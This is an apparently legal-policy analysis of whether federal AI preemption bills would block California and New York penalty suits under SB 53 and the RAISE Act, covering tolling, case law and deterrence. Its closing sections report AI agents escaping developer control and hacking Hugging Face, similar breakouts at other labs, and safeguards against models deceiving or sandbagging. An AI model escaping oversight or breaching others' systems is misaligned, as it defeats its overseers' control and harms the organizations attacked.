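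New York gives its attorney general more time. Section 214(2) of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules allows three years to sue for a penalty created by statute. The one-year limit in section 215(4) applies to penalties that private people may sue for, but the RAISE Act creates no private right of action.

### Would the ban stop the clock?

Both periods are much shorter than ten years, so most later suits would depend on tolling, the suspension of a limitation period. Section 356 of California's *Code of Civil Procedure* excludes from the limit any time when an "injunction or statutory prohibition" prevents a lawsuit from starting. New York's section 204(a) has much the same rule. A federal statute that barred California from enforcing SB 53 would bar it from filing a penalty action, so the statute would fit the ordinary meaning of "statutory prohibition".

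The text of section 356 does not limit it to California statutes, and the California Supreme Court has applied it to a federal one. In *Estate of Caravas* (1952), a family in Greece had a claim to an estate in California. During the Second World War, the federal Trading With the Enemy Act barred them from suing, and they could not send a letter while Germany occupied Greece. The court held that section 356 applied, along with a separate rule for people whom a war prevents from suing. An attorney general is less sympathetic than a family under occupation, and the wartime rule would not help the state. Still, the case is good evidence that a federal law can pause California's time limit for suing.

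A developer would have two answers. First, Congress expressly protects delayed claims when it wants to. When a bankruptcy stay blocks creditors from suing, federal law gives them at least 30 days to sue after the stay ends, and the House moratorium had no such provision. Second, a state tolling rule that preserved ten years of penalties would frustrate the ban's purpose, so the ban should preempt that rule too.

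Neither argument against tolling seems strong enough. Congress had less need to write a tolling clause for state claims because the states already had their own tolling rules. Those rules also apply to lawsuits of every kind, so they do not regulate AI, and pausing a filing deadline does not enforce anything against anyone.

*McIntosh* is less helpful to the states on this point. The Ninth Circuit warned that people could still be prosecuted if Congress restored the money, but it noted that prosecutors have five years to bring marijuana charges, and its latest example of when Congress might do so was "four years from now". The judges seem to have assumed that the limitation period would keep running. They had no reason to consider a state tolling statute, but their warning would have been much weaker if the spending bar had been sure to last ten years.

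Relying on tolling could also be risky for a state that considers the ban unconstitutional. If California waited until 2035 and a court then held that Congress had lacked the power to pass the ban, the company could argue that no valid prohibition had ever stopped the state from suing, so the one-year filing period had expired long ago. California could avoid this risk by filing within the ordinary period and asking the judge to pause the case. If the ban proved valid, the judge would probably dismiss or pause the suit, and the state would have lost little.

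California's legislature could remove much of the doubt by amending SB 53, since the House wording did not stop states from passing laws. It could add a longer limitation period or exclude the years of any federal ban when counting the time to sue. Amending the law before the existing deadlines passed would be safer, because the US Supreme Court has held that states may not revive criminal charges after the time for bringing them has expired, and a developer would argue that the same rule should apply to penalties.

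### A breach in 2028

Suppose the House ban took effect on 4 July 2025. A large frontier developer's framework promises that outside experts will test each new model before release. On 1 March 2028 the company releases a model without those tests, breaking its framework and so violating both state laws. The approximate deadlines for a penalty action would be:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
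| Limitation period | 1 year | 3 years |
| Deadline without tolling | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2031 |
| Deadline with tolling | July 2036 | July 2038 |
| Oldest violation the state could reach in July 2035 without tolling | July 2034 | July 2032 |

Without tolling, both claims expire years before either attorney general may lawfully file them. A developer could still be sued after the ten-year ban for violations near its end, because those would be recent enough to pursue (last row).

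With tolling, every violation since the laws took effect would still be open to suit on the day the ban ended. California's attorney general would then have twelve months to investigate and file suits covering nearly a decade, and much of the evidence would be gone. If the company in this example redacted its framework in early 2028, SB 53 would let it discard the full text in early 2033. The employees who decided to skip the tests might also have left long before the suit.

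Violations that continue after the ban expires would be easier to pursue. A developer that has no framework on the day after the ban expires is breaking SB 53 on that day. The attorney general could sue over that current failure without asking a court to penalize conduct during the ban, and the limitation period would hardly matter. A skipped test or an unreported incident happens once, so if it happened during the ban, the attorney general would have to sue over past conduct, and the limitation period would matter more.

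### Would later penalties be fair and constitutional?

The constitutional rule against punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened would not help a developer much, even if a court treated the civil penalty as a punishment. SB 53 already prohibited the conduct in 2028, with the same maximum penalty. The developer's better argument is that it relied on a federal statute that barred states from suing.

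Four justices addressed a similar argument in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), but the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide it. Illinois required companies to register certain takeover offers with the state. In January 1979, MITE set out to buy the shares of Chicago Rivet & Machine, an Illinois manufacturer, without registering, and asked a federal court to declare the Illinois law invalid. On 2 February the judge temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law against MITE, and three days later MITE published its offer. The takeover never went through, but the Illinois official in charge said he would seek penalties for the offer if he won on appeal.

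In Edgar v. MITE Corp., the Supreme Court had to consider whether Illinois's secretary of state could sue MITE for violations committed while an injunction blocked enforcement, because the case would be moot if the injunction protected MITE permanently. The majority left that question for a later penalty suit, then held the Illinois law unconstitutional, so no such suit could follow.

Justice John Paul Stevens thought the injunction gave MITE no lasting protection. In his view, it only barred an official from enforcing the Illinois law while the injunction was in effect, and a federal judge has no authority to grant "dispensation from a valid state law." If higher courts upheld the law, the state could seek penalties for what MITE had done in the meantime. Federal law would not require Illinois courts to accept the injunction as a defense, though they could choose to.

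Justice Thurgood Marshall, in a dissent that Justice William Brennan joined, would have presumed instead that an injunction permanently protected a company from penalties for anything it did while the injunction was in force. The presumption would not apply if the injunction expressly gave only temporary protection. He reasoned that a company deciding whether to act takes "little solace from temporary immunity" if the state can punish it later. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with Marshall that the case was moot but did not discuss the reasons.

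An attorney general could cite Stevens's view that a bar on enforcement does not excuse violations committed while it is in force. But his opinion rested largely on limits to judges' power that do not apply to Congress, and he also wrote that a conflicting federal rule can nullify a state law. Congress could therefore have given AI developers permanent immunity, and the dispute would be over whether the ban did so.

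Marshall's reasoning matches a developer's complaint more closely, but his presumption is hard to extend to the moratorium. To get its injunction, MITE had to show serious doubt about the Illinois law and a risk of irreparable harm. The injunction protected only MITE, and Marshall stressed that Illinois could still prosecute everyone else. The House ban would have protected every AI developer in the country for ten years, including companies with no objection to SB 53. Marshall also limited his presumption to penalties. He would have let a state undo the continuing effects of an unlawful takeover, and by the same logic California could at least require a framework once the ban ended.

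*Edgar* would be nearly on point in one situation. A developer might use the ban to obtain an injunction against California's attorney general and publish no framework for two years, after which an appeals court holds the ban unconstitutional. The state might then try to penalize the company for those two years. Stevens and Marshall disagreed about whether a state can do that, and *Edgar* left the question open.

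An older case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), offers developers somewhat firmer support. A state commission had declared an Oklahoma City laundry company a monopoly and forbidden it to raise its prices without permission. After its costs rose, the company raised its prices anyway in 1918. Under state law, it could get a court to review the price limit only by breaking it and then appealing the penalty, which could reach $500 a day. The Court held that such heavy penalties made the right to judicial review inadequate. Justice Louis Brandeis added that even if the price limit was lawful, the state could not collect penalties that had built up during the lawsuit, as long as the company had reasonable grounds for its challenge.

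A developer could face a similar problem under an enforcement ban. If it asked a federal court to decide whether SB 53 still applied, the court would probably refuse to hear the case because the attorney general was not threatening to sue. The developer could then find out only by ignoring the law and waiting until 2035 to see whether the attorney general sued.

The comparison is still imperfect. The laundry said it could not cover its costs at the old prices, while a developer can avoid all risk under SB 53 by publishing a document and keeping the promises in it. *Oklahoma Operating* also protects a company while it is contesting a law in court, which a developer that quietly ignored SB 53 for ten years would not have done. The case would be most useful to a developer that found a court willing to hear its challenge, argued on reasonable grounds that the ban had displaced its duties, and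 lost some years later. The state probably could not collect penalties from that developer for the years of the lawsuit.

State officials' statements during the ban could matter too. Marshall pointed out that the Court had reversed convictions of people who relied on an official's assurance, including a witness who was told by a commission's chairman that he could remain silent. If California's attorney general announced that developers need not comply until 2035, a court would be reluctant to let a successor collect penalties. An attorney general who wanted to be able to sue later would do better to say publicly that the duties continued, without threatening anyone.

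A judge who thought a late penalty harsh could set a small one instead of rejecting it completely, treating the company's honest reliance on the ban as making the violation less severe. The total could become a constitutional problem if a court counted each day of a continuing failure as a separate violation. A developer that published no framework from the start of SB 53 in January 2026 until July 2035 would face a California maximum of almost $3.5 billion for about 3,470 days. The developer could then invoke the Constitution's ban on excessive fines as well as *Oklahoma Operating*. If the court counted the missing framework as a single violation, the maximum would be $1 million.

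### Violations before the ban

The House moratorium would have started before either state law took effect, so no company could have violated them before it began. If Congress passed a ban in 2027 or later, both laws would already be in effect, so companies could have violated them before the ban.

The House wording would block a suit over an earlier violation for as long as the ban lasted, because it restricted what the state could do and made no exception for old conduct. The Ninth Circuit applied a similar bar to a pending case in *United States v. Pisarski* (2020), where two men had pleaded guilty to a federal marijuana conspiracy before Congress passed the spending clause. The trial judge postponed their sentencing and later ordered the government to stop spending money on the case. The Ninth Circuit upheld that order, despite the guilty pleas, because the men had strictly complied with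 state law. It did allow the government to spend money on the appeal itself, which suggests that a state could still go to court to argue about what an enforcement ban covered. But *Pisarski*, like *McIntosh*, was about federal money, and a court might be more reluctant to halt a state's case than a federal one.

After the ban ended, the state would have a stronger claim over a violation committed before the ban than over one committed during it. The duty clearly existed at the time of the earlier violation, and the company could not say it had relied on a ban that Congress had not yet passed. Even Marshall, who favored broad protection in *Edgar*, accepted that a state could punish conduct from before the injunction. The state could probably sue over the earlier violation even if the ban had displaced developers' duties while it lasted, because a later change in those duties would not normally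 erase an earlier breach.

Timing would again be the main difficulty. Suppose a developer violates both laws on 1 March 2027, and a three-year ban with the House wording begins on 1 July 2027. By then, four months of each limitation period have passed. Without tolling, California's claim expires in March 2028 and New York's in March 2030, four months before the ban ends. With tolling, California has its remaining eight months after the ban, until March 2031, and New York has until March 2033. An attorney general who expected a ban would have good reason to sue, or if possible win a final judgment, before it began.

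### What if Congress repealed the ban early?

Congress could also repeal a ban before its ten years were over. The nineteenth-century bankruptcy cases suggest that a state could then sue over violations committed after the repeal without reenacting its law.

An early repeal would make the deadlines much less of a problem. If Congress repealed the House ban on 1 January 2029, California would still have two months to sue over the 1 March 2028 breach without tolling, and New York would have more than two years. With tolling, California would have until January 2030 and New York until January 2032.

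The developer's reliance argument would be somewhat stronger after an early repeal. In 2028, federal law would have barred state enforcement until 2035, and the developer might have skipped the outside tests partly for that reason. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts generally presume that a new statute does not take away rights that people had when they acted, unless Congress clearly says so. The developer would argue that it had a right to ten years without a penalty suit and that the repeal should not expose its past conduct to one any sooner.

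The state would answer that its lawsuit was a new event after the repeal, and that the ban had never made the conduct lawful. This answer seems better if the ban gave developers only a right not to face enforcement. In that case, the presumption would at most delay the suit until 2035, and even that delay would be odd because the purpose of the repeal was to let states enforce their laws again. If the ban had displaced the duty itself, the repeal could not turn the 2028 release into a violation, and the state could sue only over what the company did after the repeal.

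Congress could settle the matter by stating in the repeal whether states may sue over conduct from the ban years and whether limitation periods ran during the ban. It could also extend the ban in 2035, and an attorney general relying on tolling would then have to wait longer to sue, with older evidence. The Ninth Circuit similarly noted that the temporary lack of funds under the marijuana clause could become more permanent if Congress kept renewing it.

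## How would other federal proposals treat the penalties?

The proposals that followed the House moratorium would affect state penalty suits differently. The Senate's 2025 versions would have let a state sue if it gave up certain federal broadband money. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would probably have suspended many of the underlying state duties for three years. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced that July, would preempt state law with no end date, but it may spare existing laws, depending on the meaning of a word it leaves undefined. Both 2026 proposals would also create federal penalties that could grow much larger than the state ones.

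| Proposal | What states could not do | Duration | Effect on a penalty action |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | "Enforce" AI laws | Ten years | Blocked |
| Senate versions, June 2025 | Enforce AI laws after taking certain broadband money | Ten years; five in a late amendment | Possible, but the state would risk the money |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | "Establish, continue in effect, or enforce" laws on AI development | Three years | Blocked for duties that concern development |
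| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "Adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" | No end date | Unclear for existing laws; depends on "new" |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Apply rules weaker than the federal ones | No bill text yet | Blocked where the state rule is weaker |

### The Senate's funding condition

The Senate Commerce Committee's version applied only to states that took money from BEAD, the federal broadband program. California could have turned the money down and brought penalty actions as usual. If it had taken the money and sued a developer anyway, the developer would have asked the court to dismiss the case, but with a weaker defense than under the House text. The Supreme Court said in *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981) that when a state breaks a funding condition, the typical remedy is for the federal government to cut off the funds.

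That threat might still have deterred a suit. BEAD is a $42.5 billion program, and senators disagreed about whether the condition covered all of it or only the $500 million the bill would have added. Even if only the $500 million were at stake, an equal split among the 50 states would give each $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty California can seek for a single violation of SB 53.

The anti-commandeering rule would have been a much smaller obstacle to the funding condition than to the flat ban, because Congress may generally attach conditions to money that states are free to refuse.

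### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released this draft on 4 June 2026. Its central clause, quoted in the Daily Signal report *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), would not let any state "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

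The words "continue in effect" go further than the House moratorium, because California could hardly claim that companies still owed duties under a law it could not keep in effect. The attorney general therefore could not sue afterwards over a company's lack of a framework during the three years. Congress used similar words in its 1976 law on medical devices, under which states may not "establish or continue in effect" certain requirements. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this clause displaced state-law duties even in a suit by an injured patient.

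The draft might not have covered every duty in the two state laws, because it exempted state laws "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. An attorney general could argue that this exemption applies to the duties to report accidents involving released models and to publish a transparency report with each new model. The argument would not work for the duty to assess risks from models used only inside the company.

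Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) separates state laws that the draft would "preempt" from those it would "federalize", and puts SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's similar SB 315 in the second group. In either case, the attorney general could no longer sue for penalties under state law, but if a duty is federalized, someone can still enforce the federal version.

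State attorneys general would have shared enforcement of those federal duties with the U.S. attorney general, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day and reports that the federal transparency and auditing duties would expire after three years, along with the preemption. Unless Congress acted then, the state laws would probably revive, as state insolvency laws did when Congress repealed its bankruptcy acts. Developers might object that the preemption had ended any law the state could not "continue in effect," so the legislature would have to pass it again.

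The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's sponsors later split it into separate bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and its safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act.

### Does "new" save the existing laws?

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) says that no state may "adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas. The areas are the disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, auditing by third parties, and the reporting of safety incidents to government. SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate the first and third directly. The bill does not define "new", and the word has at least three possible meanings:

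- **Later in time:** The clause covers only obligations that a state creates after the federal act becomes law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would remain enforceable, but later amendments that added duties would not.
- **Additional to federal law:** The clause covers state obligations that go beyond the federal ones. SB 53 could still require a framework from a company that must have one under federal law, but not from a company that the federal rule exempts.
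- **Created by an AI statute:** The clause covers any obligation that a state places specially on AI developers, whenever the state did so. Neither law could support a penalty action in the three areas.

The first meaning is the most natural in ordinary English. The presumption against preemption, if a court applied it, would also favor the states. A developer would reply that if Congress had cared only about future laws, a ban on adopting them would have been enough, so "enforce" must refer to laws already on the books. But Congress often pairs the two verbs, and "enforce" would still stop a state from acting on a law it passed despite the ban.

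If the sponsors had wanted the second meaning, they could have copied the wording of the medical device law, which bars state requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. That wording explicitly compares state requirements with federal law, while section 9(b) does not mention such a comparison.

The sponsors' own explanation supports the third meaning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office states that the clause is "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples, so it is unlikely that the clause was meant to spare all three. At least two outside groups also seem to have assumed that existing laws would be preempted. One of them, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, asked that state laws stay in force "until their federal replacements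 are ready", in comments included in a Trahan press release archived by Capitol Releases.

Courts usually give a statute's text more weight than a sponsor's summary, so an attorney general would have a better case than the summary suggests. The result would still be hard to predict, and a state that wanted to keep its law would be better off if Congress deleted or defined the word.

The bill's sponsors narrowed the preemption between June and July. According to a release from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the July version covers only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal rules address. That helps states keep their laws on child safety and privacy, but it does little to protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate catastrophic risk.

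### Penalties outside the three areas

Even if the word "new" does not protect existing laws, both states may still be able to penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, which is one of the four grounds for a penalty. Section 9 covers the "disclosure" of a developer's safety practices, outside audits of those practices and incident reports, but it does not mention a duty to follow the practices.

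Suppose a company's framework promises that staff will disconnect a model if it passes a danger threshold, but the model passes it and staff leave it running. California could argue that it is penalizing the company for what it did with the model, regardless of what it disclosed. The company would answer that the framework is a disclosure document and that the duty to follow it comes from the same provision of SB 53 as the duty to publish it. California's argument fits the definitions better, although the words "with respect to" give a court some freedom to read the definitions broadly.

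The other grounds fit the three areas more closely. Failing to publish a framework or a transparency report is a failure to disclose, and the rule against misleading statements also regulates what companies disclose about risk. Failing to report an incident falls under the third area. It is less clear whether New York's disclosure statement fits, because it mostly concerns the company's ownership. Section 9 mentions "registration" as a condition of developing a model, but only within its definition of outside auditing.

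An outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office would preempt state regulation of frontier developers "related to the management of catastrophic risk". That wording easily covers a duty to follow safety procedures, so the proposal would also block suits against developers that break their own safety frameworks, which the enforcement ban might not stop.

Section 9(c) of the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws that "do not target artificial intelligence developers". It would therefore protect suits under ordinary consumer law more clearly than the House moratorium did. The Act would probably not block the deception claims in Bonta's suit against OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

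### Enforcement as well as enactment

The FRONTIER Act would clearly bar enforcement of the laws it covers, because it forbids states to "adopt or enforce" them. This wording is close to the airline clause's "enact or enforce", so a court would be more likely to find that the state duties themselves no longer had legal effect than it would be under the House moratorium.

The bill also has no end date. An attorney general could wait for a ten-year ban to expire, but a penalty claim blocked by section 9(b) would stay blocked unless Congress changed the law. As under the House wording, this would include claims over earlier violations. Some descriptions of the bill still give it a three-year limit, which comes from the June draft and does not appear in the July bill. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, criticized such a limit on 1 December.

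Preemption would begin on the day of enactment, but some federal duties would start later. Suppose the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and a court read it to cover existing state laws. A large developer would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework under federal law. If it took its current framework offline before then, neither a state nor the federal government could penalize it for having none. The federal duty to publish a transparency report with a new model has no grace period. Incident reports would go through a system that the Commerce Department would have to set up within 180 days.

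Outside assessments could take even longer. The largest developers would not have to hire a licensed verification organization until one existed, and would then have up to a year to do so. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warned that this auditing market "will take years to set up" while the state laws would lose effect immediately.

### May state attorneys general enforce the federal standards?

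State attorneys general can sue for federal penalties if they first opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Commerce Department. They can also sue for an injunction, which the state penalty sections do not expressly offer.

The federal government would keep considerable control over these suits:

1. The state must send the U.S. attorney general notice and a copy of its complaint before filing, or at the time of filing if earlier notice is not feasible.
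2. The U.S. attorney general may join the case and appeal.
3. If the U.S. attorney general has already sued a company over a violation, the state may not sue it over the same violation while that case continues.
4. If the U.S. attorney general sues second, the court must pause the overlapping parts of the state's case. The state may resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

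A federal administration that disliked a state's suit could therefore file its own and settle for a small sum. If the settlement counted as a binding resolution, it would probably end the state's case over that violation.

The opt-in procedure is another weak point. State attorneys general may opt in "pursuant to the regulations" of a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, but the bill says only that the under secretary "may" write those regulations. Other rules in the bill have a 180-day deadline. If the under secretary never issued the opt-in rules, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in. A state would reply that the statute itself gives it the right to opt in, and that the under secretary cannot cancel that right by doing nothing.

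### How the federal penalties compare

The general federal penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate one. This settles a question that both state laws leave open. If a large developer publishes no framework for 30 days after its deadline, and a court treats that as a single first violation under state law, the maximum penalties are:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
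|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Framework missing for 30 days | $1 million | $1 million | $30 million |
| Framework missing for a year | $1 million | $1 million | $365 million |

The federal penalty also applies to smaller frontier developers that break their duties under the bill, whereas the state penalty sections cover only large ones. Under the bill, a developer is large if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers could meet that test and still fall below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A company with high revenue that spent less than $1 billion on AI development might need a framework under state law but not under the bill.

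Under the bill, a large developer that operates a frontier model without filing a federal disclosure statement could also owe $10,000 a day, ten times New York's figure. The commerce secretary could order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating the order could cost $10 million a day. Only the U.S. attorney general could sue for that penalty. Willful violations would also be crimes, punishable by up to ten years in prison.

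The federal law would have a larger maximum penalty but would not cover everything the states now penalize. Its rule on false statements would apply only to what a developer "knowingly" says in a transparency report. SB 53 also covers careless statements and statements made elsewhere, so a company that carelessly and falsely told reporters it was following its framework might violate California's law but not the federal one. The federal rule on incidents would be stricter than California's. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt, and they would have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

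An attorney general would also have more time to sue. The general federal limitation period for civil penalties is five years, while California's is probably one.

### Trahan's revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revision replaces the ban on "new substantive obligations" with floor preemption, which removes weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones in force. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan promised to publish the full bill text later, but she had not done so by the end of November.

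Floor preemption, which is meant to protect stronger state laws, might not save most penalty actions. SB 53 is weaker than the July bill in several respects, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents and no requirement for outside audits. A suit over a late incident report could therefore fail even under floor preemption. The ban on careless misleading statements would have a better chance of surviving because it goes further than the federal rule.

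A court that compared the laws as a whole might displace all of SB 53's duties on developers, while one that compared them duty by duty would keep the stronger parts. The outcome would also depend on whether "more protective" covered penalties as well as duties. New York's deadline for reporting incidents matches the July bill's 72 hours, but New York's maximum fine does not automatically grow by the day. States could respond by strengthening their laws, which the July version would probably forbid.

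Butler argued at the December panel that Congress could instead match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve direct conflicts between federal and state law, which would avoid some of these comparisons. A developer that reports within 72 hours would meet both a 72-hour federal deadline and a 15-day state one, so a penalty suit under SB 53 would usually survive.

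H.R. 9925, the July bill, will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with the revision without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. With Democrats in control of both chambers, her version has a better chance of a hearing than before the election, though President Trump could still veto it.

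### The executive order and the courts

The December 2025 executive order cannot itself bar a penalty suit, because a president cannot override a valid state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* concludes that creating the order's litigation task force does not change what AI companies must do.

A court could still block penalty suits if the Justice Department sued and won. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the memo creating the department's task force lists several possible grounds, including that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations override it. As of early December 2026, the Justice Department is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

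The department's case against Colorado offers little guidance on how such a suit would go. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the department relied on the Equal Protection Clause and objected to the law's treatment of race, sex and religion. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no comparable provisions. xAI's First Amendment claim in the same case would be easier to reuse. The company argued that Colorado's disclosure rules unconstitutionally compelled it to speak, and a developer could say the same about a law that makes it publish a safety framework.

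## How much deterrence would an enforcement ban remove?

A ten-year enforcement ban would remove most of the financial threat behind SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but that threat is already small. The largest developers could earn back the maximum penalties within hours, and as of early December 2026 California's attorney general has not publicly sought a penalty under SB 53. The ban would matter most for duties that cost little to meet and for violations the public cannot see.

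### Putting a number on the threat

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In it, someone considering breaking a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $1 million penalty with a 10 percent chance of payment would deter a company that is indifferent to risk about as much as a $100,000 penalty it was sure to pay. A penalty paid years later deters less, because the company can invest the money in the meantime.

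The following example is only an illustration, and its probabilities are invented. Take the $7 million maximum that a developer could owe New York for three violations, and suppose it has a 30 percent chance of paying. Its expected penalty is $2.1 million. Now suppose that it commits the violations one year into a ten-year enforcement ban, so that any penalty comes nine years later than it otherwise would:

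1. The ban has a 50 percent chance of ending on time. Otherwise Congress extends it or replaces it with permanent preemption. This halves the expected penalty to $1.05 million.
2. If the ban ends, there is a 50 percent chance that courts allow a suit over conduct from the ban years. This leaves $525,000.
3. Nine years' discounting at 5 percent a year reduces that to about $340,000 in today's money.

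The ban has removed 84 percent of the expected penalty. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumption | Expected penalty |
|---|---:|
| No ban | $2.10 million |
| Ten-year ban, as above | $0.34 million |
| The ban is certain to end and courts are certain to allow the suit | $1.35 million |
| Courts have only a 10 percent chance of allowing the suit | $0.07 million |
| Lost evidence halves the chance of payment to 15 percent | $0.17 million |
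| The company discounts at 15 percent a year | $0.15 million |
| Five-year ban, four years' delay | $0.43 million |
| Three-year ban, two years' delay | $0.48 million |
| Permanent ban | $0 |

Delay alone removes about a third of the expected penalty. Most of the loss comes from doubt about whether the state will ever be able to sue, so a clear tolling rule could preserve more deterrence than a shorter ban. Cutting the ban from ten years to three raises the expected penalty by only $140,000 if the other probabilities stay the same. Those probabilities might change, though, because Congress could find it easier to let a short ban lapse. If the three-year ban had an 80 percent chance of ending on time, the expected penalty would be about $760,000.

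A court might also hold the ban unconstitutional. If a developer put that chance at 20 percent and expected the state to sue in time, its expected penalty under the ten-year ban would double to about $690,000.

In this model, the ban changes a company's decision only when the gain from a violation lies between the expected penalty with the ban and the expected penalty without it. With the first set of numbers, a developer that could save $1 million by not preparing a framework would comply without the ban but not with it. One that could save $100,000 would comply either way, and one that could gain $10 million by skipping a safety test would skip it either way. Real companies also care about things other than penalties, but the model shows which violations the penalties could plausibly prevent.

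### The penalties compared with revenue

The threshold for a "large" developer is $500 million in annual revenue, and $7 million is 1.4 percent of that. The leading developers have far more revenue. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company takes in $7 million in just under an hour.

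Anthropic and OpenAI could pay a few million dollars without difficulty. AI developers spend heavily on computing, so high revenue doesn't mean high profit, but they can also raise very large sums from investors. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that AI-related companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

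The gap is wider for decisions about when to release a model. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue earns $1.25 billion a week. If skipping a promised test brought in extra revenue equal to 1 percent of one week's sales, the company would gain $12.5 million, more than the full $7 million in penalties even if it were certain to pay them. The penalties could affect such a decision only if a court counted violations by the day, or if the company cared about the breach for other reasons.

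### What has California enforced so far?

SB 53's short record does little to support the illustration's assumption of a 30 percent chance of payment. The law took effect in January 2026, and the best-known complaint under it came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February.

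OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was its first model in that category. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before releasing the model.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in its tests, although it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel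 of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The dispute shows how hard a framework case could be to win. The attorney general would have to prove what the company's own promise meant, and then prove a technical fact that the company says nobody can yet measure well. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's transparency and safety laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. If California's one-year limitation period applies, the state has until about early February 2027 to seek a penalty for the release.

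The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face exposed a different limit, SB 53's reporting threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to require a report. Developers must report a loss of control under SB 53 only if it hurts someone, and there is no sign that this attack did. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days and that none of these incidents triggered the law.

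OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, and on 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The law would then cover events like the July attack, but Constantin does not report that OpenAI asked for larger penalties.

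California Attorney General Rob Bonta did respond to the hack, but under other laws. He announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. Around the same time, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that Bonta's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

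Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the attack. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, learned of the attack from Hugging Face only days later, and failed to follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

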